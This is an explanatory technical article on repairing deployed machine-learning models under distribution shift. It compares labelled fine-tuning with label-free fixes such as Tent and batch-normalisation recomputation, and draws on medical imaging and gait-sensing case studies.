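# Adapting a deployed model with a small labelled sample from the target distribution: accuracy gains, risks and annotation cost

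## What it means to adapt a deployed model with a few new labels

Supervised adaptation is a way to repair a machine-learning model that is already in use. Someone labels a small sample of the data the model now receives, then trains the model a little further on that sample. This can be necessary because the patterns a model learns from its training data don't always hold in the data it is used on.

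*NeuroPlast*, a study of medical image classifiers, reports on a skin lesion classifier trained on images from a Vienna collection. Its accuracy was 81.7% within that collection but fell to 65.2% on images from Barcelona, with no further training. Its sensitivity to melanoma (the share of true melanomas that it labels as melanoma) fell from an already poor 45.2% to 18.6%, which means it missed more than four in five melanomas in the Barcelona images.

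Models usually perform at least somewhat worse on data from outside the setting where they were developed. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites figures for 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which did worse on outside data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

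The *deployed model* is the Vienna classifier before it is adapted. Vienna's images and diagnoses come from the *source distribution*, the joint probabilities of inputs and labels in the training data. Barcelona's come from the *target distribution*. The *adaptation set* is the small labelled sample of Barcelona images used to update the model, and the *held-out target set* is a separate batch of labelled Barcelona images not used for training.

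### How the data can change

Write *x* for an input, such as an image, and *y* for its label. The joint probability p(x, y) splits in two ways: into p(x) · p(y|x), how common an input is times what label it carries, or into p(y) · p(x|y), how common a label is times what its inputs look like. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, sort distribution shifts by which of these factors moves while its partner stays put. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* has hospital examples, all for one bedside model that learned from intensive-care records in Boston and predicts whether a patient is about to deteriorate:

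- **Covariate shift** changes the inputs, p(x). A specialist heart centre may admit patients whose usual level of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, is higher than in Boston.
- **Label shift** changes the class frequencies, p(y). Deterioration occurs in about 4.4% of five-minute windows in Boston, and the new site's rate could be quite different.
- **Concept shift** changes the relation between input and label, p(y|x). Staff at the new hospital may step in earlier, so that patients with identical readings deteriorate less often.

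(Xiao and Snoek also name a fourth, conditional shift, where the class frequencies hold but the inputs within each class look different.)

The distinction matters when deciding whether to pay for labels. Covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs, so an adaptation method can use unlabelled data. Concept shift, in its strict form, changes the relation between inputs and labels but leaves the input distribution unchanged. A hospital could collect a million unlabelled records and find no sign of it. Only labelled records can reveal the change and be used to train the model on the new relation.

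Real moves between sites mix these kinds of shift. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared 48 time-varying measurements across three intensive-care datasets, one Swiss and two American. Between any two datasets, 18 to 29 measurements differed significantly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum. With 216,536 stays, even trivial differences can reach significance, so the effect sizes are more informative. Between the Swiss dataset and either American one, 16 to 18 measurements showed medium or large differences, compared with seven between the two American datasets. All of these differences are covariate shift, which one can see without labels.

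The causes of a drop in performance can also be impossible to separate afterwards. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, tested a model that grades eye disease from retinal photographs on a second image collection. Its sensitivity to disease that warrants referral fell from 92.7% to 35.0%. The two collections differed in both the cameras used and the rules specialists followed when grading the images, and the study could not separate the two effects.

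### Test-time training in its original form

Labels cost money, so some methods adapt a model using only the new inputs. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is an influential example. It adds a second task that needs no human labels, in which the network predicts whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The rotation applied to the image serves as the label, so nobody has to annotate it.

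The network has a Y shape. A stack of shared layers, with weights θ_e, extracts features from the image. One branch, with weights θ_m, uses them to name the object (the main task). Another branch, with weights θ_s, uses the same features to guess the rotation. During ordinary training on labelled source data, the network minimises the sum of the two losses:

$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,l_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_m,\theta_e)+l_s(x_i;\theta_s,\theta_e)\Big]$$

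Then comes a test image x, from some unfamiliar distribution and without a label. The main loss l_m is now useless, since it needs y. The rotation loss l_s needs only x, so the method minimises that, adjusting the shared layers:

$$\min_{\theta_e}\ l_s(x;\theta_s,\theta_e)$$

The standard version takes ten small gradient steps on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image. The main branch, which is unchanged, then classifies the object using the updated features, and the method discards the update before the next image. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the update, so adaptation to the new distribution accumulates.

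Getting better at predicting rotations is not guaranteed to help a model name objects. Sun and colleagues' theoretical analysis of a simplified model gives a sufficient condition, which is roughly that the gradients of the two losses correlate, so that a step that helps one task also helps the other. Their results on video frames fit this condition. Average accuracy over seven kinds of object rose from 41.4% for a plain classifier to 42.4% with joint training alone, and to 45.2% with test-time training. For dogs it went from 14.7% to 21.6%. For aeroplanes, which appear at many different angles, the test-time step added nothing to joint training. By the same reasoning, rotation would probably be a poor choice for the Vienna classifier, since a close-up of a mole has no right way up.

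The rotation branch also has to be part of the model from the start, and a hospital that buys a finished classifier usually can't add one afterwards. Later label-free methods don't need this branch, but they can fail in other ways.

### Putting real labels in

Now suppose that an expert labels a few target images. The main loss l_m becomes usable again, and the detour through rotations is unnecessary. The update can aim at the thing everyone actually cares about, and it works on any model whose weights the owner can train. The basic objective is

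$$\hat{\theta}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \text{starting from } \theta=\theta_0$$

Here n is the number of examples in the adaptation set, x_i is the i-th input and y_i is the label the expert gave it. The model with weights θ is f_θ, and its prediction for x_i is f_θ(x_i). The loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, so a confident right answer (probability 0.9 on the correct label) has a loss of about 0.1 and a confident wrong one (probability 0.1 on the correct label) has a loss of about 2.3. The deployed weights are θ_0 and the adapted weights are θ̂.

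This is supervised fine-tuning on target data, starting from the deployed weights θ_0. The starting point matters because a network with millions of weights can fit 20 labelled images perfectly in countless ways, most of them useless on new images. Taking few or small steps from θ_0 leads to a solution close to a model that already performs the task. A project can also train on target labels from a different starting point. In *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions*, Nomiya, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) "fine-tuned" a classifier for a second Japanese hospital, but started from weights trained on general photographs instead of the first hospital's model. This built a new local model, and each training run used 268 labelled lesions.

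Practical versions add details to the formula. *AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts models of patients' vital signs to new hospitals. It averages the loss over patients instead of recording windows, because ten windows from one patient provide far less evidence than ten independent samples. It also weights the classes, specifies which parameters may change, and tests the adapted model on patients who are not in the adaptation set.

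That last precaution is essential because the labelled version has to generalise from its sample, and it can fail to. It updates the model on images whose answers are already known in order to predict other images, whereas Sun and colleagues' standard version updates the model on the same image it is about to predict. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *MedAdaptAgent* that an adapted model may score well on its few labelled cases and yet do worse than the original on unseen ones.

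### One name, several meanings

Papers define "test-time training" differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the narrow sense, in which the model updates itself without access to true labels. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses the term for any training that sets up a potentially different learning problem for each test instance, which allows labelled examples. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) writes "label-free test-time training", where "label-free" would be unnecessary if the narrow sense were standard.

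Related terms are also used inconsistently. Xiao and Snoek's survey uses "test-time adaptation" only for methods that adapt to unlabelled target data. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines "test-time learning" broadly enough to include corrections from human users, but excludes improvements made only through a separate offline round of fine-tuning. Under that definition, a hospital that labels 50 scans, fine-tunes its model overnight and installs the new version in the morning is doing ordinary training. A paper's title is therefore a poor guide to whether its method needs labels. Readers can find out by checking whether the loss function includes a label, y, and where that label came from.

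### When the labels arrive

Labelled adaptation comes in forms that differ mainly in timing, and the timing decides who does the labelling and how long the update lives.

A site can collect its sample before the model goes live, as is usual in medicine. Gu and colleagues' system tries several adjustments to an existing model using a new hospital's images, and replaces the original only on evidence of improvement. In ten transfers of models that outline organs and other structures, 20 labelled images raised the mean Dice score (the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, where 1 is perfect) from 0.483 to 0.774. This large gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the split was by image and slices from one patient could land in both the adaptation set and the test set. Other fields measure their samples in other units. *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial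 measurement units* found that gains levelled off at around 50 minutes of annotated movement recordings. In Tranchellini and colleagues' sepsis study, a "small" sample can be as large as 8,000 hospital stays.

Labels can also be collected while the model is in use. In active test-time adaptation, the system asks a person to label a few selected inputs from the incoming stream. In the setting of *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model must make its prediction before it can request the true label, and it can use that label only for inputs that arrive after the label does. This particular method keeps the weights frozen and stores the labels in a memory, so it falls outside the objective above. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) sets the labelling budget as a fraction of batches and allows one label per selected batch. Active test-time adaptation requires an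 annotator to be on call while the model runs, which is a different kind of expense from a week of labelling before launch.

With language models, the labels often come with the task. A user supplies a new kind of puzzle along with a few solved examples, and the system trains on them before it attempts the unsolved one. *Adapting Like Humans* (2025) explains that Sun-style updating normally builds its temporary training set from the test input alone, whereas here the solved pairs (x_k, y_k) serve as supervised training data. Three or four pairs make a very small training set, so Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, who did this for the grid puzzles of the ARC benchmark, enlarged theirs by applying transformations to the examples. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) describes test-time updates as small and ephemeral. In a hospital, by contrast, one update may serve every patient for months,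 and a bad one does damage for as long.

### How much of the loss came back

A raw gain is hard to judge without knowing how much there was to regain. The *share of loss recovered* puts the two together:

$$\text{share of loss recovered}=\frac{A_{\text{adapted}}-A_{\text{deployed}}}{A_{\text{source}}-A_{\text{deployed}}}$$

A_source is the deployed model's accuracy on source data, A_deployed is its accuracy on target data, and A_adapted is its accuracy on target data after the update. In an invented example, a model scores 90% on source data and 70% on target data, and adaptation raises the target score to 82%. The model lost 20 points and regained 12, so the share recovered is 12/20, or 60%. A share of zero means the update didn't change accuracy on target data, and a negative share means the update reduced it.

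The same calculation works for other scores. Boumeshed and colleagues measured the model's agreement with specialists' grades using kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), which fell from 0.873 to 0.455 on the new collection. The researchers then used labels for all 1,744 target images to move the cut-points between grades, without retraining the model. This raised kappa to 0.583, recovering about 31% of the loss. AUC had fallen from 0.984 to 0.795, so the model had become worse at ranking eyes by severity, which moving the cut-points cannot fix.

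The share differs from relative gain, which is the improvement divided by the starting score. Gu and colleagues' rise from 0.483 to 0.774 is a relative gain of 60.1%, but that figure doesn't show how far the models still are from their performance on the source distribution.

The denominator can also be unreliable. Nomiya and colleagues' earlier model had a home accuracy between 0.876 and 0.957 on small image patches, and 0.711 at the second hospital. The home test had allowed overlapping patches of the same lesion into both training and validation, which tends to inflate the score. The team therefore chose not to calculate a loss or a recovery from it. Even a home score without this problem is only a reference point, because the target data may be harder or easier.

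Average performance can improve while performance on the most important cases gets worse. When Nomiya and colleagues trained their local model, overall performance rose, but recall (the same measure as sensitivity) fell for high-grade dysplasia and deeply invasive cancer. For the Vienna skin classifier, it would make sense to compute the share of lost performance recovered for melanoma sensitivity as well as for accuracy. Even recovering 100% would only return melanoma sensitivity to 45.2%, so the model would still miss more than half of the melanomas.

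## Measuring the loss and trying label-free fixes first

Calculating the share of lost accuracy that a fix recovers requires knowing the deployed model's accuracy on target data, which takes labelled target data to measure. The first labels a project buys should therefore go into the held-out target set. Labels used for training can no longer serve as a fair test, so a team that trains on its first 100 labels can't tell how much accuracy the model had lost or whether a label-free fix would have restored it.

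### How precisely a small sample measures accuracy

If the labelled images are a random sample of the target data, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy is approximately

$$\hat p \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the share of the n sampled images that the model classifies correctly. For a measured accuracy of 80%, the interval is about plus or minus 8 points with 100 labels and 4 points with 400. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels.

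A hundred labels are enough to detect a large loss. A measurement from 100 random Barcelona images would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so the Vienna skin classifier's fall from 81.7% to 65.2% would very likely have shown up, though a fall to 77% probably would not.

Sensitivity is much harder to measure, because only the melanomas count towards it. If one image in ten shows a melanoma, 100 random images contain about ten, and the interval around a sensitivity of 50% is roughly plus or minus 31 points, which is too wide to be much use. To narrow it, a hospital can add a random batch of confirmed melanomas from its records, as long as it leaves them out when it calculates overall accuracy. The formula also treats every image as independent, so the true interval is wider if some patients have several photographs in the sample.

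### Working out what changed

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that the right repair depends on the kind of shift, and that the wrong repair can do serious damage. Part of the diagnosis needs no labels. Their method runs two tests on a batch of new images. One compares the model's outputs on old and new images, and the other compares general image features from a separate network trained without task labels. Changes in how common a disease is tend to show up in the outputs, while changes of scanner mostly show up in the features. With 250 mammography exams, the output test caught only 25% of scanner changes, while the feature test caught at least 80% with every feature network except one with random weights.

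If either test finds a difference, the method estimates the new disease frequency from the model's outputs, resamples the old images to match it, and compares the features again. If the difference disappears, the change in disease frequency explains it; otherwise, the images themselves look different.

These tests can't find concept shift, but even a small labelled sample allows some useful comparisons:

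- **Count the classes.** Suppose 10% of source images showed a melanoma and 20 of 100 random target images do. The interval for the target frequency runs from about 12% to 28%, so the class frequencies have probably changed.
- **Compare the inputs within each class.** Under pure label shift, melanomas look the way they always did and there are simply more of them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests this test, with the warning that it needs enough labelled cases in every class. A difference within classes rules out pure label shift, but it doesn't prove concept shift, since a new camera also changes how melanomas look.
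- **Compare the labels of similar inputs.** If target images that closely resemble source images carry different labels, the relation between input and label has changed. In Boumeshed and colleagues' study, having the same specialists grade a few dozen images from both collections would have helped to tell new grading rules from new cameras.

For tabular data, software can do some of this work. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for a small set of columns whose relation to the label has changed and which together explain the model's drop in performance. They report that the method needs few samples from the new domain. Other methods may need far more. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) fits one model to the old labels and another to the new ones, then compares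 how much each input contributes to their predictions. This revealed the change in an artificial case where the label changes from x₁²·x₂ to x₁·x₂² while the inputs stay the same, but the demonstration used 50,000 samples.

### When a new threshold is enough

If only the class frequencies have changed, there is no need to retrain anything. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, give the example of a bank that sorts customers' messages. Normally one message in ten is a complaint, but after a service outage it's four in ten. Complaints read the same as before, but the model's probabilities still reflect the old frequency. Bayes' rule corrects them:

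$$p_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_s(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}$$

The subscripts s and t stand for source and target. Suppose the model gives a message a 30% probability of being a complaint. The correction multiplies 0.30 by 0.4/0.1 and the remaining 0.70 by 0.6/0.9, then rescales the results so they add to 1. The probability of a complaint becomes 72%.

The new class frequencies can come from counting classes in the labelled sample or from applying expectation-maximisation to unlabelled data. This procedure starts with the old frequencies, corrects every prediction, averages the corrected predictions to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies stop changing. Iqbal and colleagues tested it on Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options, while simulating changes in class frequency. They measured calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence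 and how often it is right. The correction reduced this error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, and had no clear effect on three other datasets. Recalibrating with labelled data reduced it much further, even though those labels came from before the simulated shift.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which draws on 30 medical image classification tasks, recommends that a hospital first estimate how common each class is at the new site, then recalibrate the model's probabilities, and only then set the decision rule.

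AUC helps to show whether such a correction is enough. It compares sick patients with healthy ones, so a change in their proportions doesn't affect it. If accuracy has dropped but AUC hasn't, a new threshold or a frequency correction is the first thing to try. If AUC has clearly fallen, as it did for Boumeshed and colleagues, a new threshold won't be enough, and a frequency correction could even make things worse because it assumes that only the proportions have changed.

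### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

Most label-free methods target covariate shift, as Xiao and Snoek note. The simplest one works on networks with batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each internal feature z and rescales it:

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

During training, the layer stores the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature over the source images. A new scanner that produces darker images can shift these features, so the stored values no longer match them and later layers receive values outside the range they were trained on. The fix is to pass a batch of unlabelled target images through the network and replace the stored μ and σ with those computed from that batch, leaving the learned weights unchanged.

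A very small batch gives unreliable estimates. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore blend the old and new values:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

Here n is the number of target images, and the source mean is weighted as if it came from N images. The variance σ² follows the same formula.

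Schneider and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and compression. A standard network's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. It reached 48.6% with batches of only eight images, and batches larger than 32 to 64 images added little.

The method needs the images in a batch to share the same problem, as images from one scanner would. When the researchers mixed different kinds of damage in a batch, the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The method also didn't help networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Many newer networks, including most vision transformers, have no batch-normalisation layers.

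Recomputing the statistics can also fail when class frequencies change. If most images in a batch are melanomas, the batch average is close to the average melanoma, and subtracting it removes part of what makes a melanoma recognisable. Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, measured this on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object with the same sort of artificial damage. When the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, recomputing the statistics did worse than leaving the model alone. They add a module, trained beforehand on labelled source data in many different class mixes, to correct the resulting errors. It added 18.1 points at that level of imbalance, but it requires access to the source data.

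### Entropy minimisation, and why errors compound

Entropy minimisation goes further and changes some of the weights. It uses the prediction entropy

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. With two classes, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90/10 split has 0.33, so lower entropy means a more confident prediction. The best-known version comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. For each batch of unlabelled images, Tent takes these steps:

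1. Recompute the batch-normalisation statistics on the batch.
2. Make the predictions and compute their average entropy.
3. Adjust the scale and shift that follow each normalisation, in the direction that lowers this entropy. These make up less than 1% of the model's weights.
4. Carry the adjusted weights over to the next batch.

*WISE-ATTA* states the observation behind the method, that many shifts make a model less confident without changing the class it predicts. If the model's best guess is still usually right, making the model more confident in that guess should help. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, Wang and colleagues cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recomputing the statistics alone cut it to 17.3%, so most of the gain didn't require changing the weights.

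Pushing a model further toward its best guess does harm if that guess is usually wrong. A classifier trained on handwritten digits misclassified 71.3% of photographed house numbers, and Tent raised that error rate to 79.8%.

Tent can also lower accuracy when the model already performs well. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested it on 75 combinations of damage type and severity from CIFAR-10-C. Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, while recomputing the statistics alone raised it by 12.2. But each method did worse than the unchanged model in six or seven combinations. These were mostly mild changes, such as slight fog or altered brightness, where the unchanged model was already about 90% accurate or better. Measuring the model's accuracy first would identify most of these cases.

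Pseudo-labelling, a close relative of entropy minimisation, trains the model on its own confident predictions as if they were true labels. Both methods can compound errors. When an update reinforces a confident mistake, the model becomes more likely to give similar inputs the same wrong answer, and the next update reinforces those mistakes too.

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) shows that entropy minimisation can fail badly, using tissue images from five hospitals. A model from hospital 2 labelled 15.0% of hospital 5's images as tumour, when the true share was 50.4%. Many tumour images had shifted to the "normal" side of the decision boundary. Entropy minimisation didn't move the boundary but pulled these images further into the normal group, until the model labelled every image as normal. At hospital 4, the model started closer to the truth,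 labelling 37.2% of images as tumour against a true 50.2%, and the same procedure raised its share to 47.6%.

One defence is to skip the inputs the model is least sure about. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, found that including such high-entropy images hurts adaptation. They also penalise changes to the weights that matter most for source data, because label-free updates can cause forgetting too. Filtering by entropy can't remove confident mistakes, though. Nielen and colleagues instead give every predicted class equal weight in the update. On the five-hospital data, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) from 87.4% to 96.5%, while plain Tent reached 87.9%. The two hospitals above have about as many tumour images as normal ones, which suits equal weighting. I expect few real clinics to have that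 balance.

A simpler safeguard is to compare the share of cases that the model assigns to each class with the share in the labelled sample. A mismatch as large as hospital 5's is a good reason not to run entropy minimisation.

### Using a few labels to choose a fix

Developers can also use labels to decide which fix to apply and when. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PORTAL, a controller that uses a few labels to choose among ready-made predictions. The main candidates come from the unchanged model, the model with recomputed batch-normalisation statistics (BN), the model with predictions averaged over each image and its mirror image (flip), and the model with both fixes (BN+flip).

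On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, BN+flip raised accuracy from 57.5% to 79.7% without any labels. But on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 22.6% when the model had trained only on photographs and images arrived grouped by class. PORTAL, which chose a candidate for each batch, scored 51.3% in the same setting.

Selection prevented a large drop in accuracy on PACS, but it beat doing nothing by only 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10-C it scored 79.3%, slightly below using BN+flip everywhere. In these two tests, using labels to choose a fix protected against a bad one but added hardly any accuracy.

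PORTAL needs few labels because it finalizes every candidate's predictions before requesting any, so each label shows which candidates got that image right. If they all predicted "dog", the label can't show which candidate is better. PORTAL therefore groups images by their pattern of predictions. One group might hold the images where the unchanged model predicts "dog" and BN+flip predicts "horse". PORTAL uses the labels to estimate how common each true class is within a group, weights each group by its share of the batch, and directs new labels to groups where another candidate disagrees with the one that currently looks best.

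PORTAL stops buying labels once no rival can catch up. To check this, it works out how each rival would stand if all the remaining labels went in that rival's favour. It also stops when another label would cost more than it could gain. If a rival trails the leader by an estimated d in accuracy, and s is the standard deviation of that estimate, the expected gain from all further labelling is at most

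$$\sum_{\text{rivals}}\frac{\sqrt{d^2+s^2}-d}{2}$$

If there is one alternative and its accuracy is 5 points lower, give or take 5, further labels could add at most about 1 point of accuracy on average.

On CIFAR-10-C, PORTAL used about 612 labels, while three rival selectors used 7,065 each and scored between 78.3% and 79.2%. A separate PACS experiment suggests that the catch-up check matters most, since removing the cost rule changed nothing at the study's main label price. Methods that perform similarly are still hard to rank. When Zhang and colleagues used 75 random labels to compare BN+flip with an average of several candidates' scores on two kinds of image damage, they had a 24% to 39% chance of picking the worse one.

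More labels help only if they are representative. Let Δ be the better candidate's true advantage in accuracy, b the bias that comes from how people picked the cases to label, and σ the standard deviation of the comparison on a single case. After m labels, the chance of choosing the worse candidate is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{m}\,(\Delta+b)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take an advantage of 3 points and a σ of 50 points. With random labels, b is zero, and the chance of a wrong choice falls from 27% at 100 labels to under 1% at 1,600. Now suppose that staff label mostly difficult cases, on which the worse candidate happens to do better, and that this produces a bias of minus 5 points. The chance of a wrong choice is then 66% at 100 labels and 95% at 1,600. The extra labels only make the wrong choice more certain.

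Old labels can mislead in a similar way. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues abruptly changed which classes were correct for each pattern of predictions. A version of the selector that gave all its past labels full weight requested no new ones and kept its old choice, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. Giving older labels less weight raised accuracy to 67.7%. A hospital that has chosen a fix should still label a few new cases a few months later.

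### Keep the model, use a free fix or buy training labels

Before any labelling starts, the people responsible should write down what accuracy they need, and what sensitivity for the cases that matter most. They then label 100 to 400 random target cases and choose as follows:

1. **Keep the model** if the whole interval lies above the requirement. If the interval straddles it, label more cases for measurement.
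2. **Use a free fix** if one closes the gap. Try a new threshold or a frequency correction if AUC has held up, and recomputed statistics if the inputs have all changed in a similar way. Try Tent only if the model's predicted class shares are close to the labelled ones. Score every fix and the unchanged model on the same labelled cases, with inputs arriving in the order and mix they will have in use. Picking the best of several on a small sample flatters the winner a little, so a close result needs fresh labels to confirm it.
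3. **Buy labels for training** if the best free option still falls short, which is likely under concept shift. Keep the first sample out of the adaptation set.

Using labels for training can improve accuracy more than using them only to choose among existing predictions. In another PACS experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 393 labels per run to train a small correction to the model's scores and to choose when to apply it. Accuracy rose from 59.7% with BN+flip alone to 72.6%. Whether such a gain is worthwhile depends on the cost of each label.

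## How much accuracy a small labelled sample recovers in medicine

In medical studies that report enough data to calculate the recovery, a modest labelled sample has often restored about half of the accuracy a model lost at a new site. Results range from about a tenth of the loss to more than all of it, and many are based on small groups of patients.

The most detailed measurements are for freezing of gait, a symptom of Parkinson's disease in which people briefly can't step forward despite intending to walk. Clinicians measure it by reviewing video frame by frame. *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units* tests a model that measures it from motion sensors on the legs and pelvis instead. The researchers trained the model on 85 people at KU Leuven in Belgium, then tested it on 256 people in six outside cohorts.

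### Fifty minutes of annotated walking

The main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here expresses how closely the model and the experts agree on the percentage of time each patient spends frozen:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{patients}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{patients}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The numerator is the true variance between patients. The denominator adds the variance from any constant offset between the raters (σ²_raters) and from all other disagreement (σ²_error), so an ICC of 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose experts estimate that three patients spend 10%, 20% and 30% of the time frozen, and the model estimates 20%, 30% and 40%. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC is only 0.67 because the model is always 10 percentage points too high.

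The model's intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.886 at Leuven (95% interval 0.79 to 0.90) but averaged 0.562 in the outside cohorts (interval -0.01 to 0.78). Fine-tuning on 50 minutes of annotated recordings from each cohort raised the average to 0.732, recovering 52% of the loss. Pairs of human raters scored between 0.73 and 0.99 in earlier studies, so the adapted model only just reached the bottom of the human range.

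Agreement on the number of freezing episodes was only 0.573 at Leuven, fell to 0.298 in the outside cohorts, and rose to 0.623 there after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore recovered 118% of the loss, so the adapted models did better on the outside cohorts than the original did at Leuven. Episodes in most of the outside cohorts last much longer than Leuven's, which probably makes them easier to count.

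To find out how much data the model needed, the researchers divided each cohort's patients into seven groups, trained on six and tested on the seventh, and repeated this until every group had been tested. They gradually enlarged the training sets from 10 minutes to 360, adding patients while keeping the proportion of frozen time constant. Gains levelled off at about 50 minutes, after which more data added no more than one percentage point.

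The plateau is less certain than it looks, because the averaging method flattens the later part of the curve. Stanford's recordings ran out at 60 minutes and those of three other cohorts ran out by 150 minutes, so the researchers carried each cohort's last score forward when they averaged.

The 50 minutes is the length of the recordings, and the study didn't measure how long experts take to annotate them. Fifty minutes of recordings could come from five patients at Stanford or from 50 in the Mobilise-D cohort, who each did a one-minute task.

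### Why the cohorts differed

Results differ greatly between cohorts, which the averages don't show. In the table, the scores are ICCs for time frozen, the share recovered is calculated with Leuven's 0.886 as the source score, and false alarms are the average number per trial without freezing.

| Cohort | Patients | Before | Fine-tuned | Share recovered | Trained from scratch | False alarms, before and after fine-tuning |
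|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 7 | 0.616 | 0.847 | 86% | 0.932 | 0.13 → 0.40 |
| Twente | 21 | 0.610 | 0.838 | 83% | 0.961 | 1.05 → 0.20 |
| Radboud | 25 | 0.481 | 0.761 | 69% | 0.444 | 1.38 → 0.17 |
| Federal University of ABC | 35 | 0.417 | 0.625 | 44% | 0.676 | 4.79 → 1.17 |
| Xuanwu | 12 | 0.824 | 0.845 | 34% | 0.522 | 2.46 → 0.28 |
| Mobilise-D | 156 | 0.426 | 0.478 | 11% | 0.337 | 0.34 → 1.07 |

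Fine-tuning reduced false alarms from an average of 1.69 to 0.55 per trial. The original model often misclassified the deliberate stops in Radboud's walking task as freezing, and fine-tuning corrected most of these errors. The researchers also simulated an expert who deletes every false alarm in trials without freezing. This gave an ICC of 0.893 without retraining, compared with 0.761 from fine-tuning. However, the simulated expert made no mistakes, and a real one would have to check new recordings for as long as the model is in use.

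The annotators at Stanford seem to have counted long spells of shuffling as freezing. This is concept shift, because similar movements have different labels at the two sites. Fine-tuning taught the model to detect these spells and improved its estimate of time frozen, but it also produced more false alarms, and agreement on the number of episodes fell from 0.556 to 0.480.

False alarms tripled in the Mobilise-D cohort, whose patients mostly have mild symptoms. Their episodes last just under one second on average, against about three seconds at Leuven. Some of these patients came from Leuven itself, so a change of hospital can't fully explain the problem. When a third expert annotated 29 of the trials, the ICC with the original labels was 0.757 for time frozen and 0.543 for the number of episodes. The adapted model scored 0.540 and 0.756 on the same two measures. When experts disagree this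 much, more labels of the same kind may not help much.

### When starting afresh wins

The researchers also trained new models from random weights on the same 50 minutes of data. On average, these did worse than the fine-tuned models, with an ICC of 0.645. Their ICC levelled off at 0.708 with 90 minutes of data and, for episode counts, at 0.528 with 270 minutes. But they estimated time frozen better than the fine-tuned models did at Stanford, Twente and the Federal University of ABC.

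One likely reason is that the original model had learned patterns that didn't suit the new data. Stanford used its own labelling rule. Twente and the Federal University each used a single sensor, while the Leuven model takes input from five, so the researchers filled the missing channels with zeros. This can't be the full explanation, because Xuanwu's patients also wore only one or two sensors, yet training from scratch did badly there.

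The amount of freezing in the recordings may also matter. Each training set kept its cohort's proportion of frozen time, so 50 minutes contained about 13 minutes of freezing at Stanford, 12 at Twente and 9 at the Federal University. Radboud and Mobilise-D, where fresh models did worse, had only four and two minutes. Xuanwu had the most, about 22 minutes, but the Leuven model already scored 0.824 there without local labels. Training a fresh model therefore seems most promising when the sample has many examples of the important class and the original model performs poorly at the site.

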